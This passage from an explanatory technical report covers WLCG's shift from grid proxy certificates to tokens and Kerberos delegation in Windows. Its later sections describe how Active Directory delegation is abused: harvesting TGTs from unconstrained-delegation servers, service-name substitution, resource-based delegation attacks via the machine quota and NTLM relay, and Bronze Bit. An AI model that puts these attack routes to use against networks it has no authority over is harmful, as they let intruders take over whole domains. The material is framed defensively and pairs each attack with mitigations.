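The refresh token stays in Vault because a thief could do too much with it if it travelled with the job. The storage servers can verify that CMS permits the copy without identifying the person who requested it.

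CMS switched most of its storage to token-based transfers in autumn 2024. A year later, its jobs still used tokens only in tests, according to *Progress in the WLCG Transition to Tokens* (Litmaath, 2025). If a token-based upload fails, the job tries again with a proxy certificate.

### Data Challenge 2024

WLCG first tried tokens at large scale in February 2024, in a 12-day rehearsal for an upgraded LHC that should start around 2030. The organisers aimed for a quarter of the data traffic expected from the upgraded machine. They added transfers to the normal workload, first from CERN to the main national centres and then between sites of every size. Traffic easily reached the target of 1.2 terabits per second in the first pattern, and reached the target of 2.4 for several hours in the fuller one.

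Arora, Agostini and colleagues report in *WLCG/DOMA Data Challenge 2024 Final Report* that FTS transferred 33 million files, totalling 249 petabytes. About half travelled with tokens and half with certificates. Whether a transfer used tokens depended mostly on whether the sites' storage was ready, so this was not a controlled comparison.

The experiments used tokens in different ways. Balci, Litmaath and Nappi (2024), in *IAM @ Data Challenge 24*, give the load on each experiment's issuer:

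| Experiment | What one token covered | Tokens issued | Peak requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Many files | 2.6 million | 5 |
| CMS | Many files | 2.7 million | 200 |
| LHCb | One file | 3.4 million | 120 |

The issuers stayed up but slowed down badly. IAM stored every token in a database, and some tokens lasted 30 days, so the databases filled faster than IAM could clear them. Requests timed out and transfers failed.

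LHCb had submitted nearly all its transfers at the start, so many of them waited in the queue long enough to need new tokens. FTS tried to refresh the tokens, but the overloaded issuer often did not answer in time. FTS then started transfers with tokens that had expired or were about to expire, and those transfers failed. LHCb's token-based transfers succeeded significantly less often than its certificate-based ones.

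For ATLAS, the part of FTS that refreshed tokens overloaded FTS's database. ATLAS switched off refreshing on 20 February, but transfers still failed, even though its tokens lasted six hours. The next day it switched off tokens completely to pursue its traffic target.

Testing before and during the challenge also revealed smaller problems with refreshing. When FTS exchanged tokens that lasted ten hours, it unexpectedly received ones that lasted one hour. Refresh tokens initially worked only once, so if a bug stopped FTS from saving the newest one, it could no longer refresh the associated access token. In other tests, FTS displayed tokens in web addresses and error messages, where other people could have copied them, so its developers added a filter before the challenge.

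Haste caused much of this. FTS had supported tokens only since November 2023, and its developers had knowingly left the code for refreshing tokens inefficient to meet the deadline. ATLAS also lost speed for reasons unrelated to tokens, including a scheduling component whose cycle took three hours instead of the usual ten minutes or so.

ALICE, the other large LHC experiment, did not use IAM for its transfers. It used its own data system, which has issued tokens for two decades, and exceeded its target rates. Its task was simpler, since it only sent data from CERN's buffer storage to long-term storage at eight centres, but its result shows that tokens themselves did not cause the trouble.

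### Long-lived tokens for single files

The safest token covers one file and expires within the hour. CMS transferred about 900,000 files a day in 2024 and calculated that, at seven tokens per file, it would need more than six million such tokens a day, or about 70 a second. If each token covered a whole dataset, CMS would need about 50,000 a day, less than one a second.

CMS therefore uses tokens that cover a dataset, and FTS still exchanges and refreshes them. ATLAS instead kept tokens for single files and gave up short lifetimes. FTS uses these tokens as they are, without contacting IAM. If a token expires in the queue, the transfer fails and Rucio has to deal with it. The reasoning, according to Dack (2024), in slides also titled *WLCG transition from X.509 to Tokens*, is that a thief could use a stolen token for some time but do little damage with it. ATLAS began using these tokens at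 15 sites in August 2024, with a two-week lifetime, and at first did not use them at weekends.

| | CMS | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| One token covers | A dataset | A file |
| It lasts | Hours | Days |
| While a transfer waits, FTS | Refreshes the tokens | Does nothing |
| A thief with one writing token can damage | Many files, briefly | One file, for longer |

An intruder in FTS would be in much the same position as an intruder in Ana's broker. With the CMS method, the intruder could take refresh tokens for every dataset in the queue and perhaps keep renewing them. With the ATLAS method, the intruder would get tokens for the files in the queue but could not renew them. Either outcome is far better than an intruder collecting proxies that open everything.

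WLCG lets a reading token cover all of an experiment's files, since a thief who reads physics data does little harm. It places much tighter restrictions on `storage.modify`, which also permits deletion.

In practice, tokens often last as long as proxies did. The tokens that CMS uses to submit jobs last a week, and so do its users' proxies. Tokens improve security mostly by limiting what they allow and where they work. According to notes from a WLCG meeting in May 2025, long-lived but tightly limited tokens seemed acceptable to everyone. A revised profile published that September sets more realistic lifetimes for different uses.

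### If the issuer stops

Holders depend on IAM for new tokens, so it has to be available whenever someone needs one. CMS wants outages of its computing grid to stay well below 1 per cent of the year. With tokens that last a week, CMS could tolerate up to a few days of issuer downtime a year. With one-hour tokens, the issuer would have to be available 99.7 per cent of the time, which allows about 26 hours of downtime a year.

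If IAM went down, existing tokens would keep working at first, because storage servers check them offline with a saved copy of IAM's public key. Jobs and transfers that depend on refreshing their tokens would fail as those short-lived tokens expired, while ATLAS's queued transfers could continue. But under the original profile, a server keeps its copy of the key for about six hours, and for a day at most. If it could not then fetch the key again, it would have to refuse even valid tokens. WLCG therefore plans to host the keys separately from IAM.

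A server could also check each token with IAM as it arrives, which would make revocation possible. Balci, Short and colleagues reject this for WLCG because the load on the issuer would be unpredictable and possibly unacceptable. These checks would also make every use of a token depend on IAM.

CERN has since moved IAM to several clusters of machines, and each experiment's issuer can now produce about 1,000 access tokens a second, five times CMS's peak in the data challenge. Each issuer still relies on a single database. In September 2025, the developers expected IAM to stop storing access tokens there in version 1.13, but at a WLCG call the following month they postponed the change to version 1.14. CERN asked for an early copy so that ATLAS could use more tokens "without risking a potential collapse of their IAM service".

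Running copies of IAM at other laboratories would help, but it would add complexity and new ways to fail. Experiments could also issue some tokens themselves, as ALICE does. Dack, Agostini and colleagues reported in a 2025 follow-up with the same title that ATLAS had successfully tested this on a small scale, with Rucio signing its own tokens for transfers. LHCb intends to try the same with its own data system, DIRAC.

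This brings back part of the old arrangement, because Rucio could make a credential for FTS on its own. Losing Rucio's signing key would be much more dangerous than losing Ana's proxy, though, since a thief could use the key to make tokens for any of the experiment's files. Each site would also have to recognise more issuers, and WLCG's *Token Transition overview* (2025) raises the question of whether security incidents would become harder to contain.

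According to the same overview, from 6 May 2025, a document on the effects of issuer outages was due by the end of the year, possibly with tests in which CERN would take the service down. At the meeting later that month, members of the working group thought the analysis needed to happen immediately, and they wanted a quick simulation of an outage to help them decide whether to set up subsidiary issuers. Litmaath's schedule in September still gave the end of the year as the deadline. *A workflow based approach to risk assessment and analysis* (Kelsey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate exercise examining the threats that tokens create in each kind of work.

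### The timetable

The final version of the timetable, which WLCG (2022) published in August of that year, set ten tentative milestones. The main ones turned out as follows:

| Goal | Planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments stop using VOMS's administration servers | February 2023 | CERN switched off the last of them in June 2024 |
| HTCondor ends support for GSI | March 2023 | May 2023 |
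| European sites move to newer HTCondor versions | March 2023 | Some sites still ran unsupported versions in September 2025 |
| Enough storage accepts tokens to run the data challenge on them alone | March 2024 | About half the transfers used tokens |
| Jobs read and write files with tokens | March 2025 | CMS was still testing this in September 2025, and ATLAS hoped to start by the end of the year |
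| Users no longer need certificates | March 2026 | Almost certainly missed |

Litmaath's September 2025 schedule does not mention the March 2026 goal, but it implies that meeting it is very unlikely. CMS did not expect to run jobs with tokens alone until the third quarter of 2026. At LHCb, an unresolved problem with the token profile was blocking progress for jobs and users. The schedule puts the end of certificates and VOMS in early 2028, after another data challenge in 2027.

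Transfers switched to tokens faster than jobs did. The share of ATLAS's FTS traffic that used tokens rose from about a quarter in May 2025 to about half in September, while CMS's share stayed at about 5 per cent.

Accounting is one unexpected obstacle. The software that counts each experiment's use of European sites reads the experiment's name from the VOMS proxy, and tokens have no agreed field for it. For now, LHC jobs can keep carrying proxies for this purpose, even where nothing else requires them. Litmaath reports that HTCondor's developers had built and tested a solution but not yet released it.

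### Projects left with certificates

Some users lost their certificates before their projects were ready. CILogon, an American login service for researchers, announced in May 2023 that it would stop issuing them. CILogon (2025) says that certificates were a significant expense and that its subscribers no longer needed them. It removed the option for users in May 2025 and closed the certificate service in July. *Retiring X.509 Credentials in favor of SciTokens*, from the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, set 20 May 2025 as the date when LIGO's own services would stop accepting certificates, including unexpired ones.

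The notes from the WLCG meeting cast doubt on CILogon's statement about its subscribers. (The notes are undated, but they summarise a workshop held in early May 2025 and describe CILogon's shutdown as happening "this month".) One participant reported that all experiments hosted by Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, were using tokens exclusively. A comment added to the notes contradicts this. American members of Belle II, an experiment at the KEK laboratory in Japan, could not move to tokens and had to register for new certificates from other authorities, mainly CERN and KEK. DUNE, a neutrino experiment based at Fermilab, was in a similar situation, though CILogon was helping it to add tokens. DUNE had used tokens in production since at least 2023, according to Dack and colleagues, so it had probably moved only some of its tasks. According to the comment on the notes, most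 experiments still used certificates for storage.

Changes on the wider web are another reason to move away from certificates. Some experiments use a server's certificate to log in to other servers. According to the notes, Google's Chrome browser will probably stop accepting certificates that can be used both to identify a server and to log in to others, which may force Let's Encrypt to stop issuing them. The notes conclude that the grid must stop depending fully on certificates within one or two years.

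Smaller projects may find this hardest. Bockelman called "scaling down" to them the current challenge, especially for token issuers. CERN has a team to run IAM for the LHC experiments, but a small collaboration has to run its own issuer or find someone else to run one.

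## How does Kerberos let one service act for a user at another?

The LHC experiments are starting to rely on a central server for every credential, as Kerberos has done since MIT began using it in 1986. The agreements between organisations that put grid designers off are unnecessary within a single organisation, and Kerberos became the normal way to log in to a company's Windows network.

### Tickets

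The central server is the key distribution centre (KDC). It stores a secret key for every user and service, and each of them has a copy of its own key. Kerberos documents call users and services "principals". Maria's key comes from her password. The same key both encrypts and decrypts, so these are not key pairs.

A ticket is a record that the KDC encrypts so that only one service can read it. Neuman, Yu and colleagues (2005), in *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*, set out how Maria would use tickets to log in and open her company's expenses page:

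1. Her computer asks the KDC for a ticket-granting ticket (TGT). The KDC sends one with a session key, a temporary key that it encrypts with Maria's key. Her computer needs her password to decrypt it.
2. When she opens the page, her computer presents the TGT to the KDC and asks for a service ticket for the web server.
3. The KDC puts Maria's name and a new session key in a service ticket and encrypts it with the web server's key. It also sends her computer a separate copy of the session key.
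4. Her computer sends the web server the ticket, along with the current time encrypted with the session key.
5. The web server decrypts the ticket, takes out the session key and uses it to check the time.

The encrypted time in step 4 is the proof of possession, so the clocks on the two machines have to agree, typically to within about five minutes.

The TGT saves Maria from typing her password for every service. Until it expires, anyone who has it and its session key can get a ticket in her name for any service. A service ticket establishes only who she is, so the web server still has to decide what she may do.

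### The second hop

The expenses page needs data from a database that lets each employee read only certain rows, so the web server should query it as Maria. But the KDC encrypted her service ticket with the web server's key, so the database cannot read it. The web server cannot request another ticket in her name either, because her TGT is on her own computer.

The company could give the web server's own account access to every row and trust the page to show each employee the right rows. But the web server could then become a confused deputy, and the database's log would record the web server as the user for every query.

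### Neuman's restricted proxies

Clifford Neuman, one of the original designers of Kerberos, proposed a more general solution in *Proxy-Based Authorization and Accounting for Distributed Systems* (1993). His "restricted proxy" consists of a certificate, in which the user lists restrictions and includes a new key, and a separate copy of that key, which the holder uses to prove possession. The restrictions can name the permitted files and operations, set a spending quota, or limit the proxy to one use, as a cheque number does.

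The holder can add restrictions and pass the proxy on. If Maria gave the web server a proxy and the web server needed help from a report service, the chain might look like this:

```
Certificate 1   "read Maria's expenses"   signed with Maria's key   contains key P1
Certificate 2   "only for March"          signed with P1            contains key P2
```

The web server sends both certificates and P2 to the report service but keeps P1, so the report service cannot drop the March restriction. Macaroons and Biscuit later narrowed tokens in a similar way. An earlier scheme by Karen Sollins also let each party add restrictions, but the final server had to ask an authentication server whether the chain was genuine. Neuman's method let the final server check the chain itself.

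This chain doesn't identify the web server, because anyone with P1 could have signed certificate 2. In another version, Maria names the web server in certificate 1 and the web server signs certificate 2 as itself, which leaves an audit trail.

Because the design uses shared keys, each proxy works at only one server. To get around this, Neuman proposed a proxy for the KDC's ticket-granting service, which would then issue proxies with the same restrictions for other servers.

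He designed this model for version 5 of Kerberos, which took three things from it:

- Tickets have a field for restrictions. The KDC can add restrictions when it issues one ticket on the basis of another, but it cannot remove any.
- A proxiable TGT lets Maria's computer get a ticket for one particular service and give it to another machine. For example, she could let a print server fetch her files from one file server.
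- A forwardable TGT lets her computer get another TGT for a different machine to use. That machine then has complete use of her identity.

The restrictions field deals with the problem that made restricted proxy certificates unattractive. Under the 2005 standard, the KDC copies restrictions that it does not recognise into new tickets, so it needs no update when an application defines a new one. The service that receives a ticket must refuse it if it contains a restriction the service does not recognise. But Neuman and colleagues warn that many implementations of the previous standard ignored unknown restrictions, which would have given the holder more access than the user intended.

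With proxiable and forwardable tickets, Maria's computer decides whether to delegate. Proxiable tickets are safer, but her computer has to identify in advance which database the web server will query. According to Microsoft's *3.2.5.1 Request Flags Details*, Windows clients never request proxiable tickets, which left forwarding as the way for a Windows user to delegate.

### Windows 2000: handing over the master ticket

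Microsoft's first scheme, now called unconstrained delegation, uses forwarding. An administrator marks the web server's account as trusted for delegation, and the KDC sets a flag in its replies about that server. When Maria's computer finds the flag, it gets a second TGT and sends that TGT and its session key to the web server. The web server uses this TGT to ask the KDC for a database ticket in her name.

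The administrator decides which services to trust, but nobody limits which other services they can reach on the user's behalf. Microsoft's *1.3.3 Protocol Overview* points out that the web server can use the forwarded TGT to get a ticket for any other service, and so can an intruder who takes over the server.

The database ticket names Maria as the client and does not mention the web server. It carries a "forwarded" flag, which the KDC sets on every ticket it issues from a forwarded TGT. The database could therefore detect that she had forwarded her authority, but not to which machine.

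### Windows Server 2003: a list on the front-end account

Constrained delegation replaced the forwarded TGT with a list of permitted services. A domain administrator, who manages the accounts for a whole Windows network or a large part of it, adds the database to a list on the web server's account. The web server can then use Maria's service ticket as evidence that she has contacted it. Microsoft calls this extension of Kerberos S4U2Proxy, short for "Service for User to Proxy". Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation* and the protocol overview give the messages:

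1. Maria's computer gets a service ticket for the web server and presents it with her request for the expenses page. The ticket must be marked forwardable.
2. The web server sends the KDC its own TGT, Maria's service ticket and the name of the database. It also sets an option that tells the KDC to take the client's name from Maria's ticket.
3. The KDC checks the signature on the data about Maria's groups and permissions in her ticket. It then looks for the database on the web server's list, and refuses the request if it is not there.
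4. The KDC makes a ticket for the database. It names Maria as the client, copies in the data about her groups, and adds the web server to a record of the services that have acted for her.
5. The KDC sends this ticket and a session key to the web server.
6. The web server presents the ticket to the database and proves that it has the session key.
7. The database applies Maria's permissions and returns her expenses, and the web server shows them to her.

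In simplified form, the ticket in step 6 contains:

```
client           maria
service          database
groups           staff, sales
target           database
passed through   web server
```

Maria's computer plays no part in steps 2 to 6. According to Microsoft, the client cannot control whether a service delegates, or detect that it has. An administrator can protect users by marking their accounts as unsuitable for delegation or by adding them to the Protected Users group. That group is empty by default, according to Compass Security's *Kerberos Deep Dive P4 Unconstrained Delegation* (2025).

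The list limits where the web server can act, but not what it can do there. If Maria may change her bank details in the database, the web server can change them too, even though the expenses page only needs to read. The list also doesn't distinguish between users. Neuman's restrictions could have handled both cases, but someone would have had to write them for each request.

### Tickets for users who never used Kerberos

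Suppose Maria works from home and logs in to the expenses page with a password and a code from her phone. Brown explains in *Exploring S4U Kerberos Extensions in Windows Server 2003* that Kerberos works poorly over the internet because of how firewalls on the user's side are usually set up. The web server therefore has to identify her another way, so it has no Kerberos ticket from her to show the KDC.

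The other 2003 extension, S4U2Self ("Service for User to Self"), covers this case. The web server sends the KDC Maria's user name and asks for a ticket from Maria to the web server itself. The KDC issues one as if she had requested it. Microsoft calls this protocol transition, because the user starts with one login method and continues with Kerberos. The web server can read her groups from the ticket to decide what to show her, but it cannot use the ticket at any other service.

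To query the database, the web server has to present the ticket to the KDC under S4U2Proxy, and the ticket must be forwardable. Microsoft's *3.2.5.1.2 KDC Replies with Service Ticket* specifies that, under constrained delegation, the KDC makes the ticket forwardable only if an administrator has set a separate flag on the web server's account. If an administrator has marked Maria's account as unsuitable for delegation, the KDC should not make the ticket forwardable even if that flag is set.

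The KDC has no evidence that Maria is present. It relies on the web server to have checked her password and code, and the web server could name the finance director instead. Microsoft's *5.1 Security Considerations for Implementers* concludes that a service with both extensions has "a degree of power similar to that of the KDC itself", and that companies must protect it nearly as strongly as the KDC. The service can use that power only at the services on its list, but it can act there as nearly any user, including people who have never visited the page.

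### Windows Server 2012: the target decides

Under the 2003 scheme, the people who ran the database could not control which front-end services could delegate to it. According to Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview*, they also had no way of knowing which services those were, even though an intruder in any of them might reach the data. The two services also had to be in the same domain, so a company with several domains might fall back on unconstrained delegation.

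Resource-based constrained delegation keeps the list on the database's account instead. The list contains the front-end services that may act for users at the database, and the database's administrator can edit it. The front end can be in another domain. The messages are much the same, except that the KDC checks the web server against the database's list.

| Scheme | Who decides | What the web server can reach as Maria |
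|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (2000) | An administrator trusts the web server, and Maria's computer forwards her TGT | Any service |
| Constrained (2003) | A domain administrator lists the targets on the web server's account | The listed targets |
| Resource-based (2012) | The target's administrator lists the permitted front ends on its account | Any target that lists the web server |

The database's administrator still cannot use this list to block a front end. Under Microsoft's *3.2.5.2.3 Using ServicesAllowedToReceiveForwardedTicketsFrom*, the KDC checks the database's list only if the web server's own list has not already allowed the request. So leaving the web server off the database's list has no effect if a domain administrator has put the database on the web server's list.

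Resource-based delegation also dropped a safeguard. The flag that permits protocol transition is on the front end's account, which the database's administrator may not control, so the KDC behaves as though the flag were always set. In place of the flag, the KDC marks each user's ticket to show whether the user proved their identity to the KDC or a service merely asserted it. The database's administrator can write a rule that refuses users whose identity was only asserted, but has to know that the marks exist.

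### What the database does with the record

RFC 3820 left records like the one in step 4 of the trace out of proxy certificates. Microsoft requires the KDC to keep this record by copying the existing list of services into each new ticket and adding the service that made the request. Because the KDC writes the list, a service in the chain cannot leave itself out.

The ticket mixes impersonation and delegation, because the client field contains only Maria's name but the record names the web server. A service can check the record to confirm that a ticket did not come directly from the user. The protocol doesn't require this check, and the database treats the request as Maria's either way.

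Microsoft describes the record as mainly an aid to auditing. The KDC logs an event each time someone asks for a service ticket, and the event has a "Transited Services" field. The monitoring advice in Microsoft's *Event 4769* covers account names, network addresses and weak encryption, but not that field. An investigator could use the field to find out that the web server had made a query, though it probably does little to stop one.

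Support outside Windows was patchy. From release 1.9, MIT's version of Kerberos let applications read the delegation path, but only in its own format, according to K5Wiki's *Projects/SignedPathNamingExts*. In 2017 a developer of Samba, an open-source alternative to Windows servers, reported that Samba's KDC was filling in the record wrongly (Metzmacher 2017, *The content of the S4U_DELEGATION_INFO PAC element is filled wrong*). Samba has since fixed this. Such an error is easy to miss because the ticket still works.

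Williams (2014) proposed the opposite default in a draft standard, *Impersonation Naming Attribute for the Generic Security Services Application Programming Interface (GSS-API)*. An application that did not support the new scheme would receive the web server's name instead of Maria's, so it could not mistake a delegated request for her own. That is safer, but older databases would apply the web server's permissions, and the page would probably stop working until somebody updated the databases. Microsoft's choice let companies introduce delegation without changing their databases.

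Kerberos tickets also have an older list, which names the realms that helped to identify the user. A realm is the set of users and services under one organisation's KDC, such as a Windows domain. Neuman and colleagues use this list for access control by requiring a server to reject the ticket if the list includes a realm that the server does not trust for that user. They add that an untrusted KDC could have made up the list. Windows does not check the list for untrusted realms.

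### How far the chain can go

The database can use its ticket from Maria to act for her at yet another service, provided that the ticket is forwardable and the lists allow it. Microsoft gives an example with four services. If the web server calls a report service, which calls the database, which calls an archive, the record grows like this:

| Service that requests the ticket | Ticket is for | Services in the record |
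|---|---|---|
| Web server | Report service | Web server |
| Report service | Database | Web server, report service |
| Database | Archive | Web server, report service, database |

The protocol sets no maximum number of hops. Unlike the signer of a proxy certificate, a service cannot limit how many more hops may follow. Each hop takes another request to the KDC, and the chain can continue until it reaches a service that has no permission to delegate further.

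At each hop, the KDC checks only the service that is asking and its target. An administrator may have allowed the web server to delegate only to the report service, but Maria's identity can still reach the archive because later hops depend on other lists. Kerberos has no equivalent of SPKI's intersection rule for destinations, so an administrator has to follow the lists from one account to the next to find out where Maria's authority could end up.

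## How did Kerberos delegation become an attack path?

An intruder can follow the same lists. Windows keeps them in Active Directory, a database of a network's users, computers and permissions. It runs on servers called domain controllers, which also act as the KDC. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), a guide by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, says that every user can see enough of the database to look for weaknesses, and that intruders who study it sometimes understand a network better than its owners do.

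An attacker who takes over a service that can act for its users can act for them too. Microsoft designed its 2003 and 2012 schemes to limit the damage, but from 2017 researchers showed that several of the limits were weaker than they looked.

### A server full of master tickets

Unconstrained delegation, the Windows 2000 scheme, is dangerous even when it works as designed. The expenses page needs to act for Maria at only one database, but her computer sends it her TGT, which works everywhere. The web server keeps it in memory with the TGTs of everyone else who has connected. An intruder with administrator rights on that server can copy them all. If a domain administrator has opened the page, the intruder gains control of the domain.

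The agencies describe several ways an intruder can make an account connect to the compromised server, instead of waiting for a privileged account to do so. One uses the Print Spooler, the Windows service that manages print jobs. If the spooler is running on a domain controller, the intruder can make the domain controller connect, then use the domain controller's TGT to get administrative access to it.

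An intruder in a grid broker could also collect the credentials of everyone the broker was serving. But a scientist's proxy certificate gave no control over a certification authority, whereas a domain controller issues everyone's credentials.

This weakness follows from the design, so it has no single discoverer. Microsoft responded with the 2003 scheme but kept the old one. *Another Word on Delegation*, a 2018 article from the security company SpecterOps, presumes this was for backward compatibility. In CLA's *Abusing Unconstrained Delegation via Service Principal Name hijacking*, a penetration tester says that clients grant the old kind of delegation far too often, and that he has yet to see a case where they needed it.

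### A service name that the holder can change

The 2003 lists name individual services. An administrator can let the web server delegate to file sharing on a particular machine, for example, without listing that machine's remote administration service. In 2017 Alberto Solino, who worked on a widely used library for testing network security, found that this distinction did not hold. A simplified ticket shows why:

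```
Not encrypted                  service name    file sharing
Encrypted with service's key   client          maria
                               forwardable     yes
Encrypted, signed by the KDC   groups          staff, sales
```

The service name is outside the encrypted part of the ticket, so whoever holds the ticket can change it. The receiving service accepts any ticket that its key can decrypt, whatever name is on it, and services that run under the same account share a key. Solino used a ticket for file sharing to run commands on the server as an administrator.

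The effect is worst if the listed target is on a domain controller. An attacker can use permission for one minor service there to reach the directory, including the stored password data for the whole domain.

Solino wrote for SecureAuth that Microsoft told him this was expected behaviour. Programs that run under the same account can already interfere with each other, so Windows treats them as a single party. Administrators who want different delegation settings for two services have to run them under different accounts. That position is coherent, but Solino had not seen it in Microsoft's documentation, and administrators chose services one by one on the settings screen.

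The 2012 scheme grants permission per account, which reflects the real limit more accurately but does not narrow it. The scientific grid's tokens avoid the problem because the issuer's signature covers the audience field.

### Taking the service's word

Normally, Maria's own ticket proves that she has logged in. With protocol transition, as Joss explains in *Kerberos Deep Dive* (2025), the web server creates this proof itself, so Kerberos relies on the server's claim that she has logged in.

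If the web server can use protocol transition, an intruder who takes it over needs only a person's user name to act for them. Otherwise, the intruder can act only for people who connect to the server.

Microsoft intended this, so there was nothing to patch. As a safeguard, only domain administrators can switch on protocol transition, unless they give that right to others. But the power belongs to the service's account, and some of these accounts have passwords that a person chose. Any user can ask the KDC for a ticket to such a service, and the KDC encrypts the ticket with a key derived from the password. The user can then guess passwords on their own computer until one fits, without the service detecting it. The agencies recommend using accounts with 120-character passwords that Windows sets and changes automatically.

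With delegation, a web server's own account does not need access to every row in the database. A break-in at a service with protocol transition removes much of this benefit, because the intruder can pose as any employee and so read nearly all of those rows. The intruder may also be able to pose as the database's administrator.

### One attribute in a directory entry

Resource-based delegation, the 2012 scheme, stores its list of permitted services in an attribute of the target's Active Directory entry, so anyone who can edit that attribute can add a service.

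Organisations had already given out rights to edit computers' entries, and the new attribute made those rights much more powerful. In October 2018 SpecterOps described an attack that used them, and credited the idea to the researcher Elad Shamir. Someone who could edit a computer's entry and also controlled a service with protocol transition could add that service to the computer's list. The service could then connect to the computer as one of its administrators.

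In January 2019, Shamir went further and reported in *Wagging the dog* that the service did not need the protocol transition flag, because the KDC treats the flag as set under the resource-based scheme.

So any service account would do, but most ordinary users do not have one. By default, though, Active Directory lets each user add up to ten computers to the domain, which saves administrators some work. A computer's account can act as a service, and whoever creates it sets its password. Any employee, or anyone with an employee's password, could therefore create the service account needed for the attack.

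The attacker still needed a way to edit the target's entry. Computers can edit this attribute on their own entries, and NTLM, an older Windows login protocol, often lets an attacker relay a login. An attacker who gets a computer to log in to a machine they control can pass the login on to a domain controller and change the entry as that computer. Crowe, a consulting firm, describes a version that doesn't require an employee's password to start.

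Shamir found that one combination of these weaknesses let a user take full control of any Windows 10 computer in a domain with default settings. *Kerberos Resource-Based Constrained Delegation* (Lewis, August 2019) describes security testers who had a low-privilege account on a fully patched workstation. After trying several other approaches, they turned to one of Shamir's attacks, which started from the function for changing a user's profile picture.

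Shamir also found that a service without the protocol transition flag could combine the two schemes to get the same access to the targets on its 2003 list. Administrators who had deliberately left protocol transition off therefore could not rely on that setting. In July 2025, Joss still described the combination as a known technique.

Microsoft declined to issue a security update. It told Shamir it would instead improve its documentation on how to configure services, and it recommended several features, including resource-based constrained delegation. This reply makes sense if the scheme works as its designers intended and the fault lies in who may edit the entry. But Microsoft also chose the default quota of ten computers and left each customer to change it.

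### Bronze Bit

The flaws described so far result from the design, and Microsoft chose to leave them in place. In 2020 Jake Karnes of the security company NetSPI found a flaw that Microsoft did fix, which he named Bronze Bit (CVE-2020-17049).

The KDC stops a service from delegating by setting a ticket's forwardable flag to "no". It does this when Maria's account is protected from delegation or when the web server lacks protocol transition.

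In the simplified ticket above, the flag is in the part that the KDC encrypts with the service's key but does not sign. The web server has that key because it has to read the ticket, so it could decrypt the ticket, change "no" to "yes" and encrypt it again. The KDC relied on the flag but could not detect the change.

NetSPI's *CVE-2020-17049* reports that the flaw broke two of three protections. A service without protocol transition could act as if it had that ability, and a service could act for users whom administrators had specifically protected. Shamir had already found a way around the first restriction, so the loss of the second was probably more serious. The third protection, the delegation lists, still worked, so an intruder needed control of a service that some list allowed to delegate and could reach only the targets that the lists permitted.

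The repair was simple in principle. The KDC now computes a signature over the rest of the ticket with its own key and stores it in the signed part. If a service changes the flag, the signature no longer fits and the KDC rejects the ticket. Introducing this took eight months:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2020 | Microsoft released a first patch, which caused login failures, and then an emergency update |
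| 8 December 2020 | Domain controllers signed new tickets but still accepted unsigned ones, unless an administrator chose to enforce signatures |
| 13 April 2021 | Administrators could no longer turn signing off |
| 13 July 2021 | Domain controllers required signatures, and administrators could not override this |

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases Out-of-Band Update for Kerberos Authentication Issues* covers the emergency update. The later stages were necessary because networks usually have several domain controllers, and one that required signatures would have refused tickets from one that did not yet add them. Tickets issued before the change could also remain valid for a week. Microsoft warned that the December update alone did not fully fix the flaw, and told administrators to update every domain controller, then wait at least a week before enforcing signatures.

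Other companies' software also had to change. In January 2021 Kosek (2021) reported on Red Hat's bug tracker that logins between its identity server and a Windows domain would fail under enforcement until Red Hat's KDC produced the new signature.

In November 2022 Microsoft began another staged repair to ticket signatures, and *KB5020805* scheduled the last step for October 2023. In July 2025 Eliran Partush of the security company Silverfort found that an attacker between a service and the KDC could change which user the service was impersonating. According to Partush, in *CVE-2025-60704*, Windows still supported an obsolete checksum and skipped one of the checks on the KDC's replies. Microsoft patched the flaw on 11 November 2025. Silverfort's *You win some, you CheckSum* says that the attacker first needed stolen credentials to access the network, but could then take over the whole domain.

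### Evidence of use in real attacks

The best public evidence comes from the guide that six agencies published in September 2024. It covers 17 techniques that the agencies had observed against Active Directory, which CISA's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* calls the 17 most common. They include guessing a service account's password from its ticket, collecting TGTs through unconstrained delegation, and abusing the right to add ten computers to a domain.

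The guide does not include victim counts or how often intruders used each technique. It has no separate entries for protocol transition, resource-based delegation or Bronze Bit. Intruders may rarely use these, or investigators may rarely recognise them, since a ticket obtained by impersonating a user looks much like an ordinary one. The agencies say that once an intruder has copied TGTs from a server, the next stage is harder to detect.

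Evidence about risky settings is also limited. SpecterOps' *WriteAccountRestrictions (WAR)* (October 2025) describes data collected on failover clusters, groups of Windows servers that take over from one another when one fails. In that data, by far the most common route to compromising a cluster was that a built-in group such as "Everyone" or "Domain Computers" could edit the delegation list of the cluster's accounts. If the group is "Domain Computers", a user who creates a computer account under the default quota can then edit the list, because Windows puts every new computer in that group. This finding ranks the weaknesses of one kind of system, so it does not show what share of companies are exposed.

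Administrators grant some of these permissions by accident. When they create a computer's entry in advance, they can choose who will later join the machine to the domain. *Abusing forgotten permissions on computer objects in Active Directory* reports that this option also gives the chosen person the right to set up resource-based delegation to the machine. BloodHound, a tool that maps such permissions, did not show this right at the time.

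### Defences, and why few networks have all of them

The most direct protections are the Protected Users group, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Server 2012 R2, and a flag that stops services from delegating an account. Tarlogic's *Kerberos (III)* notes that no account has the flag by default. Members of the Protected Users group also cannot log in with NTLM, so anything that depends on NTLM stops working for them.

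Marking only people's accounts leaves a gap because, as Silverfort's *Delegation Part Two* points out, services can also impersonate computer accounts. Crowe advises marking domain controllers' accounts, but warns against putting computer or service accounts in Protected Users because that disrupts them.

The agencies recommend setting the quota for adding computers to zero, since usually only IT staff need to add them. A separate policy controls who may add computers, and SpecterOps notes that attackers often find the quota above zero but are blocked by that policy. Neither setting helps against an intruder who already controls some other service account. Shamir therefore suggests that organisations that do not use resource-based delegation forbid everyone from configuring it. Crowe also suggests alerts for changes to the delegation lists and for delegation requests from machines not configured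 to make them.

To prevent the relaying of logins, Shamir and the agencies recommend LDAP signing, which requires signatures on messages to the directory. Windows Server 2025 requires it by default in new domains. Antipov (2026), in *Подпись правильная, права чужие* ("The signature is right, the rights are someone else's"), reports that SpecterOps found a way around it in 2026. A domain controller checked the signature correctly but could then carry out the request with a different account's rights. This made it a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. Microsoft patched the flaw on 13 October 2026, and there were no confirmed attacks by 1 December.

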